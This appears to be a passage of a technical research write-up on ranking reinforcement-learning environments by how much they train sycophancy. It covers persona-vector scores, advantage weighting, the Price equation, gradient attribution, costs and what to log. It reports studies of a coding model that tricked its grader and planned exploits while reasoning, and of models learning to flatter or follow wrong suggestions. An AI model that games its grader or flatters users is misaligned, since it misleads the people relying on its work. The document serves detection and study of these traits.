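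Yang and colleagues cut each text off at 1,024 tokens and dropped examples whose scored part lay entirely beyond that point. This kept scoring fast. Scoring a sample of about 12,000 texts from every stage of SmolLM3's training took about 35 minutes on one GPU. For a model that reasons at length before answering, though, the same limit could exclude the whole answer.

Yang and colleagues also scored the reasoning and the answer separately, and reported the answer's score. Suppose a rollout has 1,800 tokens of reasoning with an average projection of 0.2, and 200 tokens of answer with an average projection of 2.0. The average over the whole rollout is (1,800 × 0.2 + 200 × 2.0) / 2,000 = 0.38, so a strongly sycophantic answer could be missed if the reasoning were included in the score.

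However, scoring only the answer can miss a decision the model makes while reasoning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a monitor on a coding model that had learned to trick its grader. The monitor flagged 14 responses that passed a rule-based check for exploits in the final answer. An LLM judge found exploit-related reasoning in ten of them. In one, the model had committed to an exploit but stopped before writing any answer. Keeping both scores is safer, especially since GRPO gives the reasoning and the answer the same advantage.

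### Short passages in long rollouts

Averaging over many tokens can also hide a short passage that matters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows this with pairs of texts that differ only at the last token. The earlier activations are identical within a pair, so averaging over L tokens divides the last-token difference by L. Across 5,030 pairs, the averaged difference pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the last-token difference (cosine 0.99999) and was shorter by a factor equal to the text's length in tokens.

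In the writing environment, a model might criticize a story fairly for the first 1,960 tokens of a rollout, then tell the user in the last 40 to send it to a publisher anyway. If the projection is 1 in the criticism and 5 in the final passage, the average is 1.08. A rollout with a projection of 1.1 throughout would rank higher, even though it has no such passage.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed a similar pattern in their coding model. In one response, the monitor's score stayed low through most of the reasoning and rose when the model decided to return an object that would pass any equality check. They flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 553 responses they tested, this rule caught every one labeled as a hack, and its only false alarms were the 14 flags described above. Their monitor is a small trained network that takes the history of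 activations as input. It outperformed a difference-of-means direction built from the same data, so a developer using a plain direction should expect more errors.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes two other ways to keep a short signal from being lost. One uses the highest token score instead of the average. The other averages the scores in every window of a fixed length and uses the highest of those averages. In the story example, a 40-token window would give a score of 5. A single stray value affects the window score less than it affects the highest token score.

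Taking a maximum has drawbacks too. A rollout of 2,000 tokens has ten times as many chances to produce a stray high value as one of 200, so the ranking may favor length. The results of direct comparisons also vary:

- *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum beat the average in all twelve combinations of model and dataset for detecting hallucinations. Its classifier learned its own features, so the result may not carry over to a fixed direction.
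- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted at the last token of each text. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six cases, with a loss of up to 0.10 in AUROC. Averaging did about as well as the last token.
- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared all three on text about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. The last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two.

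The second result suggests that the developer should compute the score in the same way they built the direction, so the average is the natural starting point for a persona vector.

The average also suits a trait that runs through the whole text, such as a flattering tone. Bhalla and colleagues planted several traits in training data and found that filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that even signals of reward hacking often persisted throughout the model's reasoning, though their timing differed between models. A developer could rank rollouts by the average and by the highest-scoring window, then read those that rank high in only one list.

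### When the rollout and its baseline come from the same model

Chen and colleagues introduced the projection difference for fine-tuning data, which often comes from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, however, the rollout is already the model's own reply.

Suppose the developer samples the baseline from the same policy, meaning the same version of the model with the same sampling settings. For any prompt, the rollout y and the baseline y′ then come from the same probability distribution, so their projections have the same expected value:

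E[a(x, y) · v̂ − a(x, y′) · v̂] = 0

The projection difference therefore averages zero over all rollouts in each environment, whatever the grader rewards. This follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment. The average over a finite sample will differ slightly from zero, but only by chance.

The four replies to the dull short story illustrate the problem. Suppose their projections, from the most flattering reply to the most critical, are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Their average is 1.4, so they differ from it by +0.6, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, which sum to zero. These differences would be the same whether the flawed grader or an honest one scored the replies, although the two graders' scores would train the model in opposite directions.

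The vector filter does not solve this problem, because its average over an environment measures how sycophantic the model's replies to that environment's prompts already are. An environment full of requests for birthday messages could score high even if its grader rewards only correct spelling.

Another option is to generate the baselines with the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and process both responses with one fixed checkpoint. The average difference then starts at zero and can grow as the policy changes. This measures how much more sycophantic the model has become on each environment's prompts, but not which environment caused the change. A habit learned in one environment can appear in others, as OpenAI's goblins did, so the difference could also rise in an environment with a sound grader.

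A projection becomes informative about training once the developer combines it with the rollout's reward, for instance by weighting it by the advantage. This requires a log of complete rollouts, which public releases often lack. Yang and colleagues could not score the reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because the developers had released only the prompts and rewards. Reinforcement learning raised OLMo 3's sycophancy by 11.7 percentage points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, more than any other stage of its training.

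## Ranking environments from the scores of their rollouts

To rank environments, the developer has to combine thousands of rollout scores into one number for each environment. That number can be the mean score or the share of very high scores, both of which use only the projections. It can also be total exposure, which multiplies the mean by the amount of data, or an advantage-weighted average, which multiplies each score by the rollout's advantage. These rules can rank the same environments differently, and only the advantage-weighted average accounts for what the grader rewarded.

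### Means, tails and total exposure

Ranking environments by mean score can identify those where most rollouts show the trait, but it can miss those where only a few do. Suppose 30 of an environment's 1,000 rollouts score 6 and the other 970 score 0. The mean is 0.18, so this environment would rank below one where every rollout scores a harmless 0.2.

The tail share is the percentage of rollouts that score above a high threshold. With a threshold of 3, it is 3% for the first environment and zero for the second. Yang and colleagues put their threshold at the 97.5th percentile of a pooled sample from a model's whole training pipeline, so 2.5% of the pool lies above it. A dataset with a 6% tail therefore has a larger share of extreme examples than the pool. The tail share can miss a mild trait spread evenly across an environment's rollouts, and very short answers can inflate it because their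 scores are often extreme.

Total exposure is an environment's mean score times its number of rollouts. It accounts for volume because an environment that supplies half of the training can change a model more than a worse one that supplies 1%. However, the ranking depends on where the scale's zero lies. If one environment has 1,000 rollouts with a mean of 0.2 and another has 5,000 with a mean of 0.1, their totals are 200 and 500. If the developer centers the scores on a different sample and every score falls by 0.1, the totals become 100 and 0, which reverses the ranking.

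All three rules treat each rollout as an example for the model to imitate. That is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, but GRPO trains the model away from rollouts with below-average rewards.

### Weighting each score by its advantage

Suppose environments A and B each produce one group of four rollouts, and the same pattern of rewards:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait scores | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
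| Rewards | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Advantages | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Mean score | 3 | 1 |
| Share above 2.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Total exposure | 12 | 4 |
| Advantage-weighted average | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the average product of score and advantage, which is (3 − 3 + 3 − 3) / 4 = 0 for A and (2 − 0 + 2 − 0) / 4 = 1 for B. This weighted average ranks B first, but the first three rules rank A first.

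In A, the rewarded replies are no more sycophantic than the others, so the rewards do not select for sycophancy. A might consist of requests for birthday messages, with a grader that checks spelling. In B, both sycophantic replies earned the reward and the two plain ones did not, so the update favors sycophancy. If B's grader had rewarded the plain replies instead, the weighted average would be −1, while the other three measures would stay the same.

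The advantages in a group add up to zero, so adding a constant to all of the group's scores doesn't change the weighted average. The average therefore doesn't depend on where the scores' zero point is set, or on warmth that a prompt adds equally to every reply.

A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward gives no policy-gradient update, however high its trait scores, so it should count as zero in the environment's average. If a tenth of an environment's groups have unequal rewards and those groups average 1, the environment averages 0.1. An environment that the model has mastered may therefore contribute almost nothing late in training, even if the model's replies still flatter the user.

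The developer should use the run's own advantages rather than the raw rewards. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 produce almost the same advantages as 1, 0, 1 and 0. If four replies are equally correct and the grader gives the flattering ones an extra 0.01, that difference determines the whole update.

To find the environment that contributed most, the developer can add up each environment's weighted scores instead of averaging them. An environment that averages 1 over 500 rollouts has a total of 500, while one that averages 0.2 over 10,000 rollouts has a total of 2,000. The second probably affected the model more, even though its bias per rollout is weaker.

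Chance can also produce a high weighted average. One check is to shuffle the advantages within each group many times and recompute the average each time. In environment B, one in six possible arrangements gives a value of 1, so a single group of four is very weak evidence. Over hundreds of groups, chance differences mostly cancel.

Real effects can also cancel in the weighted average. If a grader rewards flattery toward beginners and penalizes it toward professionals, the environment's average score may be zero even though the model learns to flatter beginners. Separate averages for different kinds of prompts would reveal this. The weighted average also misses a trait that never varies within a group, or one that the rollouts do not express in a form the direction detects.

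### Selection and the Price equation

In late 2026, two research groups published formal accounts of how reinforcement learning changes traits. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They argue that discussion of how traits change currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give researchers a common way to test those arguments. They tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines, and hope that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the cause.

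In separate work published the month before, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for how much a trait changes in one update. It turned out to be the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 as an account of how natural selection shifts a population's average traits:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The trait level is the average trait score over the model's responses. For each response, s is its trait score before the update, and ω is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance of ω and s, called the selection term, is positive when responses that become more likely tend to have high trait scores.

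The second term, transmission, covers any change, Δs, in the score of the same response. The score can change when the developer reads it from the activations of a model that is changing. If one fixed checkpoint scores every rollout, Δs is zero and only the selection term remains.

Suppose the four replies in environment B each start with a probability of 25%. The update raises the two rewarded replies to 30% and lowers the others to 20%, so ω is 1.2 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second. The average trait score rises by 0.2, from 1 to 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. The covariance is also (1.2 × 2 + 1.2 × 2) / 4 − 1 × 1 = 0.2. In environment A, the same shift in probabilities leaves the average at 3.

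The advantage-weighted average has the same form as the selection term, with the advantage in place of the change in probability. For a small update to a table of equally likely replies, the two are proportional. In a language model the match is less exact because all replies depend on the same parameters, so making one reply more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including replies to prompts from other environments.

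Soubki and colleagues avoided this approximation by measuring ω directly. They ran the same responses to prompts set aside for evaluation through the checkpoints before and after each update. Their estimate therefore includes the full effect of the update on those prompts, but it cannot separate the contributions of environments mixed in one batch. The weighted average can, but it only measures selection on each environment's own prompts.

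### Traits that rise without being rewarded

A weighted average can be positive even if the grader does not reward the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response's chance of a reward depended only on its hidden quality, not on the trait, but the researchers made the trait more or less common among high-quality responses. GRPO increased the trait when it was positively correlated with quality and decreased it when the correlation was negative. The researchers call this "trait hitchhiking."

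They then tested a form of sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right from one training run to another. They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions by changing which wrong answer was suggested and checking how much the model's answers moved toward it.

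When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training. With four options, as in the paper's example question, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When suggestions were right more often, following them became a good way to earn the reward. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs at 50%, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%.

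This grader rewarded only correct answers, so a developer who reviewed it would find nothing wrong. An advantage-weighted score for following the suggestion could still flag the environment, because replies that followed the suggestion were more often correct. To fix this, the developer would change the suggestions in the prompts or penalize the trait directly, rather than correct the grading instructions.

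The difference between runs also limits what a ranking can predict. At 75%, the same kind of environment produced extreme sycophancy in two runs but not in the third. The weighted scores from one run can help explain that run but may predict the next one poorly.

In a third, more direct test of the weighted score, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features. At the start, five had the strongest positive correlations with reward, five had the strongest negative correlations, and five had almost none. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, with most of the change in the first three to five updates. The uncorrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels.

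Correlation with reward is close to what the weighted average measures, so this is good evidence that the sign of the average is informative. The size of the average is less reliable, because features with similar starting correlations changed by different amounts. The early plateau is also a reason to compute the score at every update and add up the results, since a sample from late in the run could miss most of the selection.

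The selection term had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes across updates. Because the Price equation is true by definition, this match shows only that a limited sample of responses gives a good estimate of each term. The researchers describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have occurred, not to forecast them. They also trained only the layers above the one where they read the features, which kept the scores of fixed responses from changing. In an ordinary training run, those scores can change.

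### A ranking of the training data of three open models

Yang and colleagues used the unweighted rules to rank the training data for SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They wanted to know whether preference training is to blame for sycophancy, as many researchers believe. The table compares the preference training data with the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. They scored both using each model's final checkpoint and a direction they had tested by steering. A score of zero is the average for that model's pooled training sample.

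| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, SFT | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Mean score, preference data | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Tail share, SFT | 3.2% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Tail share, preference data | 6.8% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| SFT examples per preference example | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The ranking depends on the rule used. For SmolLM3, the SFT and preference data have the same mean score, but the preference data have about twice the share of extreme examples. For OLMo 3, the preference data have the higher mean, but the SFT data have a larger share of extreme examples.

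The researchers concluded that SFT exposes a model to more sycophantic material overall because it uses far more data. Even in SmolLM3, SFT would supply about twenty times as many extreme examples as preference training (43 × 3.2 / 6.8), if the scored samples are representative. The researchers also ranked individual datasets by mean score, and the top four were SFT datasets for all three models. No preference dataset reached the top five, and those in the top ten scored at most about half as high as the top dataset.

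The volume argument works less well for pretraining. The models were already sycophantic when pretraining ended, agreeing with users' opinions 71% to 72% of the time on a test where 50% is neutral. Yet pretraining text had a negative mean score for every model, from −0.034 to −0.077, so multiplying by its enormous volume would suggest that pretraining strongly reduces sycophancy. A negative score here means only that the text is less sycophantic than the pooled average, which includes chat data.

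Preference data also allow a closer parallel to advantage weighting, because subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's shows which way training on a pair pushes the model. Chosen responses scored higher on average in all three models, which suggests that preference training should have made each model more sycophantic.

The behavioral results only partly agree. Preference training raised agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and 2.2 in OLMo 3, and left it unchanged in SmolLM3. The researchers also tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they flatter people who ask for advice. Sycophancy on both tests rose in OLMo 3 but fell in the other two models, by between 0.8 and 5.8 points.

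The scores therefore did better on the opinion test, which uses the same kind of questions that were used to build the direction. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer should be cautious about using a direction built from opinion questions to rank environments for other kinds of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues treat a high projection as suggestive evidence that a dataset caused the trait, not as proof.

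Their ranking also leaves out the reinforcement learning stages, for which only prompts and rewards were public. Reinforcement learning made OLMo 3 agree more with users' opinions and abandon correct answers more often, by 4.1 points, although its social flattery score fell by 1.1 points. The finding that SFT datasets hold the top four places therefore applies only to the data the researchers could score.

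### What the developer must log

A developer who may need to investigate a trait later should save these records during training:

- the full text of each rollout, including its prompt, reasoning and tool output, with the model's own tokens marked
- the environment and the group that each rollout came from
- each rollout's reward, and the advantage that the update actually used
- the training step, and whether the run discarded the rollout before the update
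- model checkpoints from before training and at regular intervals during it

The text of the rollouts has to be saved because the developer may not know which trait to look for until training is over. A saved sycophancy score would not help if the model fabricated facts. Saving each rollout's average activation is more flexible, but the layer, checkpoint and choice of tokens can't be changed later. It also saves little space, since an average activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, about the same as 2,000 tokens stored at four bytes each.

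The group label lets the developer recompute advantages and run the shuffling test. If the grader combines several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone, saving each separately lets the developer find which one rewarded flattery. The developer needs the training step number to add up selection over the run and to see whether an environment's weighted score was high before the trait appeared or only afterward.

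If the rollouts are gone but the prompts, grader and checkpoints survive, the developer can generate new groups of rollouts from the checkpoints and grade them to estimate what each environment was selecting for at those points in training. This cannot recover the particular rollouts that shaped the model, which could matter when identical settings produce a sycophantic model in one run but not in another.

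## How direction scores relate to gradient attribution, and what each costs

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of training on a rollout more directly than a direction score does. Kowal and colleagues connected the two by simplifying a gradient method for traits step by step, first into the projection difference and then into the vector filter. These steps show what a direction score leaves out to run faster.

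### What an influence function computes

An influence function estimates how much a behavior would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is low when the model gives the training response a high probability.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data would resist those changes.
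- ∇φ is the gradient of the behavior φ, which can be any number that varies smoothly with the parameters. A common choice is the loss on one test response.
- The minus sign reflects the fact that training moves the parameters against the loss gradient.

The formula follows from how the minimum of the training loss moves when example z gets a small extra weight ε. The total gradient is also zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, where θ is the parameter vector. Solving for the parameter shift gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), and its dot product with ∇φ gives the resulting change in behavior. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

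This derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of language models. Researchers use the formula anyway, usually after adding a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible.

A model with two parameters shows why curvature matters. Suppose φ measures sycophancy and has gradient (1, 1), and the loss has curvature 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second.

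| Example | Loss gradient | Influence without H⁻¹ | Influence with H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−4, −1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4/8 + 1/1 = 1.5 |
| Q | (−1, −2) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1/8 + 2/1 = 2.125 |

P ranks first without the correction and second with it, because it mostly affects the parameter that the rest of the data tightly constrains.

### Making influence functions affordable

The exact Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it or does without it. Four methods come up often:

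- TracIn drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and test gradients, summed over several checkpoints.
- TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection. It then rescales them so that directions in which many examples have large gradients count for less, which stands in for the curvature correction.
- LESS computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers can train instead of the whole model. It rescales the training gradients as the Adam optimizer would, compresses them to 8,192 numbers and compares them with the test gradient by cosine similarity.
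- EK-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these matrices have 34 million entries, compared with about 280 trillion for the exact version.

The choice between dot product and cosine affects which examples rank highest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that short responses tend to have longer gradient vectors, so a dot product can rank them higher regardless of content. Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, although it did not improve the results on every task.

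Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC and estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples. They included only the self-attention layers, which took less memory and gave similar results. When they kept only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores still had a correlation above 0.9 with the scores from all layers in most settings, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for the medical-advice and mathematics datasets.

### Using a trait direction as the target

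When the target is one test response, the influence function scores training examples for everything in that response. For example, the gradient of a sycophantic reply about a short story also reflects the reply's words about plots and publishers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also found that gradient similarity depends more on the format of an answer than on the content of the task.

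Concept Influence avoids targeting particular wording by using the projection onto a trait direction v as the behavior. If a(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for input x, then

f(x) = v · a(x)

Concept Influence(z) = −∇f(x_test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This estimates how much training on z would raise the projection on a test input. The developer still has to supply test inputs. Kowal and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's answers to their evaluation questions, had an LLM judge rank them for the trait, and averaged the gradients of the highest-scoring answers.

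In one example, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the influential training data by sparse-autoencoder feature. The ordinary influence function gave high ranks to features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence gave them to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the problem with using a single response as the target.

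Concept Influence also has a limitation. The activation at a layer depends only on the parameters up to that layer, so the score doesn't reflect anything the model learns in later layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used layer 20 of 28, so an example that taught flattery only through the last few layers would score zero.

### From Concept Influence to the vector filter

The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

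−∇f(x_test) · ∇L(z)

This is the TracIn score at one checkpoint, with a trait direction as the target. It omits the curvature correction, so it can be wrong in the same way as the uncorrected ranking of P and Q.

The next step applies the chain rule. A Jacobian, J, is a matrix that lists how each entry of the activation changes with each parameter. The gradient of the projection is then J_testᵀ v. For the parameters up to the chosen layer, the gradient of the loss is J_trainᵀ g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Substituting both gives

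−v · M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ

Moving the activation in the direction −g makes the training response more likely. M converts that change in the training context into its effect on the activation in the test context. Applying the chain rule loses no information as long as g covers the activation at every token. Direction scores usually use one average activation per response, which loses the differences between tokens.

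The third step replaces M with the identity matrix:

−v · g

The score no longer depends on the test input, which affected it only through J_test. The score is the same whether the developer is worried about feedback on stories or answers to medical questions.

The fourth step replaces −g with the difference between the activations for the training response y and for the model's own response y′ to the same prompt x. This gives the projection difference:

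v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The substitution is a heuristic, because the two vectors need not be parallel. The idea is that training on y moves the model away from what it would have written and toward y, so the difference between the activations for those two responses should resemble the direction of that change.

There is a partial justification at the last layer. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with that token's output vector. For one token of the training response, −g is that token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. The projection difference also subtracts what the model would produce from what the data contain, but it uses activations from reading two whole responses. At a middle layer, the difference between those activations is not guaranteed to point the same way as −g.

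The two can also differ greatly in size. If the model already flatters the user in most of its replies, training on another flattering reply would probably change it little, but the projection difference would still be large if the baseline reply happened to be one of the model's rare blunt ones.

The last step drops the baseline and leaves the vector filter:

v · a(x, y)

This discards all information about what the model would have written without the training.

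For GRPO, the last step can be harmless. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the advantage also multiplies the score throughout the derivation. A group's advantages sum to zero, so a baseline shared by all its rollouts cancels out of the group's total. The advantage-weighted average used to rank environments therefore has a basis in gradients, but still depends on the earlier approximations.

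### Checking the sign

The minus signs above ensure that a positive score means training on the example strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in the influence function but omit it from Concept Influence. The Concept Influence formula still has the right sign if its training term is the log-probability of the training response, which is the negative of the loss. But they continue the derivation with the loss, so a positive score there means that training weakens the trait.

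They then describe v · g as proportional to the projection difference, which is true only if the constant is negative. The projection difference and the vector filter have the right sign, so the sign error affects only someone who implements the gradient formulas as printed.

The sign of the influence also depends on the target, φ. If φ is the loss on a sycophantic test response, a negative influence means the training example makes that response more likely. Before ranking thousands of rollouts, a developer should check the sign on one example by training on it briefly and measuring φ again.

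### Why the Jacobians matter when domains differ

If we replace M with the identity, we assume that a push in any training context carries over fully to the test context. Suppose a programming rollout pushes the activation 2 units along the sycophancy direction and a writing rollout pushes it 1 unit. The developer's test prompts ask for feedback on stories. For simplicity, let M be a single number for each rollout, 0.1 for programming and 0.8 for writing. The effects on the test prompts are then 0.2 and 0.8, so the writing rollout matters more. Without M, the scores are 2 and 1, and the programming rollout ranks first.

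If all the training data come from the same domain as the test prompts, M may be similar for every example. Ignoring it then rescales the scores without changing their order much. M could vary widely across a mixture of forty environments.

M can also rotate a push, so training on insecure code might move the activation in a direction unrelated to "evil" in the coding context, yet raise the projection on "evil" when the model answers a question about history. A direction score would miss this. Consistent with this, Kowal and colleagues report that gradient methods performed best when the fine-tuning data were far from the test questions, and that direction scores were competitive when the two were close.

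In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) worked out how one reinforcement learning update changes next-token probabilities in any context. Each rollout's contribution is weighted by its reward and by a kernel, which measures how strongly two contexts are linked through the model's parameters. One part of the kernel is the dot product of the two contexts' final activations, and the other contains a product of Jacobians, like M.

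The first part distinguishes contexts poorly. Tomihari found that final activations from unrelated samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. When the final activations of the training context and a new context have a positive dot product, the first part of the kernel always favors the token the model sampled in training, whatever the new context is. Finer distinctions between contexts depend on the part with the Jacobians. This analysis concerns output tokens rather than a trait direction at a middle layer, so it supports the argument about M only by analogy.

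A developer can get a rough idea of M without computing a gradient for every rollout. They can compute the gradient of the projection for a few prompts from each environment, then take its dot product with the corresponding gradient for the test prompts. The result, v · Mv, measures how well a push along the trait direction carries over to the test prompts. Ten prompts from each of forty environments would need only 400 gradients, plus those for the test prompts.

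This kernel may change during training, though. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that a similar kernel stayed fairly stable in a classifier of handwritten digits, but it might be less stable in a language model during a long reinforcement learning run.

### How closely the two kinds of score agree

Kowal and colleagues compared the scores on four fine-tuning datasets. The two gradient methods, influence functions and Concept Influence, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. Concept Influence generally agreed more closely with the two direction scores than influence functions did. Sharing a trait direction as the target therefore seems to affect agreement between methods at least as much as sharing the use of gradients.

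Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran a broader comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they scored 1,000 random documents with 12 methods based on gradients, the model's activations, a separate embedding model or overlapping words. Gradient scores correlated negligibly with scores from embedding models, and methods of different types generally agreed only weakly.

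The study also measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, and no pairing of a gradient method with an activation method exceeded 65%. The activation methods compared documents with a test example instead of projecting them onto a trait direction, so the results may not apply exactly to direction scores.

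Plain gradient scores and Hessian-corrected scores predicted each other's pairwise rankings well, yet their average rank correlation was close to zero. This is probably because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each test example and allows negative weights, so it counts a fully reversed ranking as agreement. If two methods agree on some test examples and rank documents in reverse on others, the positive and negative correlations cancel in the average, but the predictions still succeed. This is another reason to check the sign of a gradient score.

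Low agreement is a problem for a developer who wants to screen all rollouts with a direction and run gradient attribution only on the highest-scoring ones. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top 5% by direction score would contain only about 5% of the rollouts that gradient attribution would rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth advise using a method from the same family for this first pass. But a developer would need a retraining test to find out which ranking is better, because disagreement alone does not show that.

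### Computing time

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column applies their times to a hypothetical GRPO run of 512,000 rollouts (1,000 updates, 64 prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt).

| Method | 1,000 examples | 512,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | 8 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 20 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 s | 165 hours |
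| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 166 hours |

The projected times assume the same hardware and responses of similar length. The times for the two gradient methods exclude the inverse Hessian, which the researchers computed once and reused. Using the other rollouts in each GRPO group as the baseline would bring the time for the projection difference close to that of the vector filter.

The twentyfold gap between the vector filter and the gradient methods can probably be narrowed. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so running both should take about three times as long as a forward pass alone. Much of the remaining gap may come from handling gradients one example at a time, which better software could speed up.

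Scoring 25,000 examples with EK-FAC took Rosser and Lee about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 2.3 GPU-seconds per example. EK-FAC used more GPU time than any other method they tried.

Gradients also take longer to compute when the developer has trained more parameters. Li and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 2 7B, which they had fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. LESS took 0.56 hours on a version trained through a LoRA adapter and 140 hours on a version with all parameters trained.

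Their own method, RepT, took 0.37 and 0.43 hours. It computes gradients with respect to the activations at one layer, like g in the derivation, rather than the much larger parameter gradients. For each example, it joins the activation at the last prompt token to the loss gradient at the first response token, then compares the result with the same vector for an unwanted output. On Llama 2 70B with LoRA, however, RepT took 4.97 hours, slightly longer than the 4.76 hours LESS took.

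### The cost of building the direction

The Goodfire study compared three ways of ranking OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs. Its direction score took 12 H100-hours, or about $30. LESS took 128 H100-hours, or about $320, and an LLM judge cost $500.

The $30 does not include the cost of building the direction. The search for suitable requests started with 8,000 requests, each in two versions, and sampled 100 responses to each version from each of two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses for toxicity.

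The study gives no price for this step, so this estimate uses its other figures. The judge cost $500 to score 756,000 responses, counting both in each pair, or about 0.066 cents per response. At that rate, judging 3.2 million responses would cost about $2,100. Generating them would add about $70, assuming 150 tokens per response and 5,000 tokens per second on an H100. The true total could be well below $2,200, because many of the responses were refusals or had a word limit, and short texts cost less to judge.

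LESS needed most of this work too, because the researchers built its target from the same 150 requests they used for the direction. Including construction, the direction would cost roughly $2,230 and LESS $2,520. The LLM judge would still cost $500, since it needs only a written description of the behavior. The judge would therefore be the cheapest of the three for a single investigation of this kind.

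Most of the construction cost came from searching for a rare behavior. A direction for an ordinary trait such as sycophancy can be much cheaper to build. The contrastive-prompt method needs only a few hundred judged responses, which would cost less than a dollar at the same price per response. A direction built from paired completions needs no judge.

### Storage per rollout

The table shows how much space different records would take for a model with 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 entries. It assumes four bytes per entry and the same run of 512,000 rollouts. Storing activations at two bytes per entry would halve their size.

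| Record | Entries | Per rollout | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction score | 1 | 4 bytes | 2 MB |
| One average activation | 4,096 | 16 KB | 8.4 GB |
| Compressed gradient (LESS) | 8,192 | 33 KB | 17 GB |
| Sketched gradient | 65,536 | 262 KB | 134 GB |
| Full gradient | 7 billion | 28 GB | 14.3 million GB |

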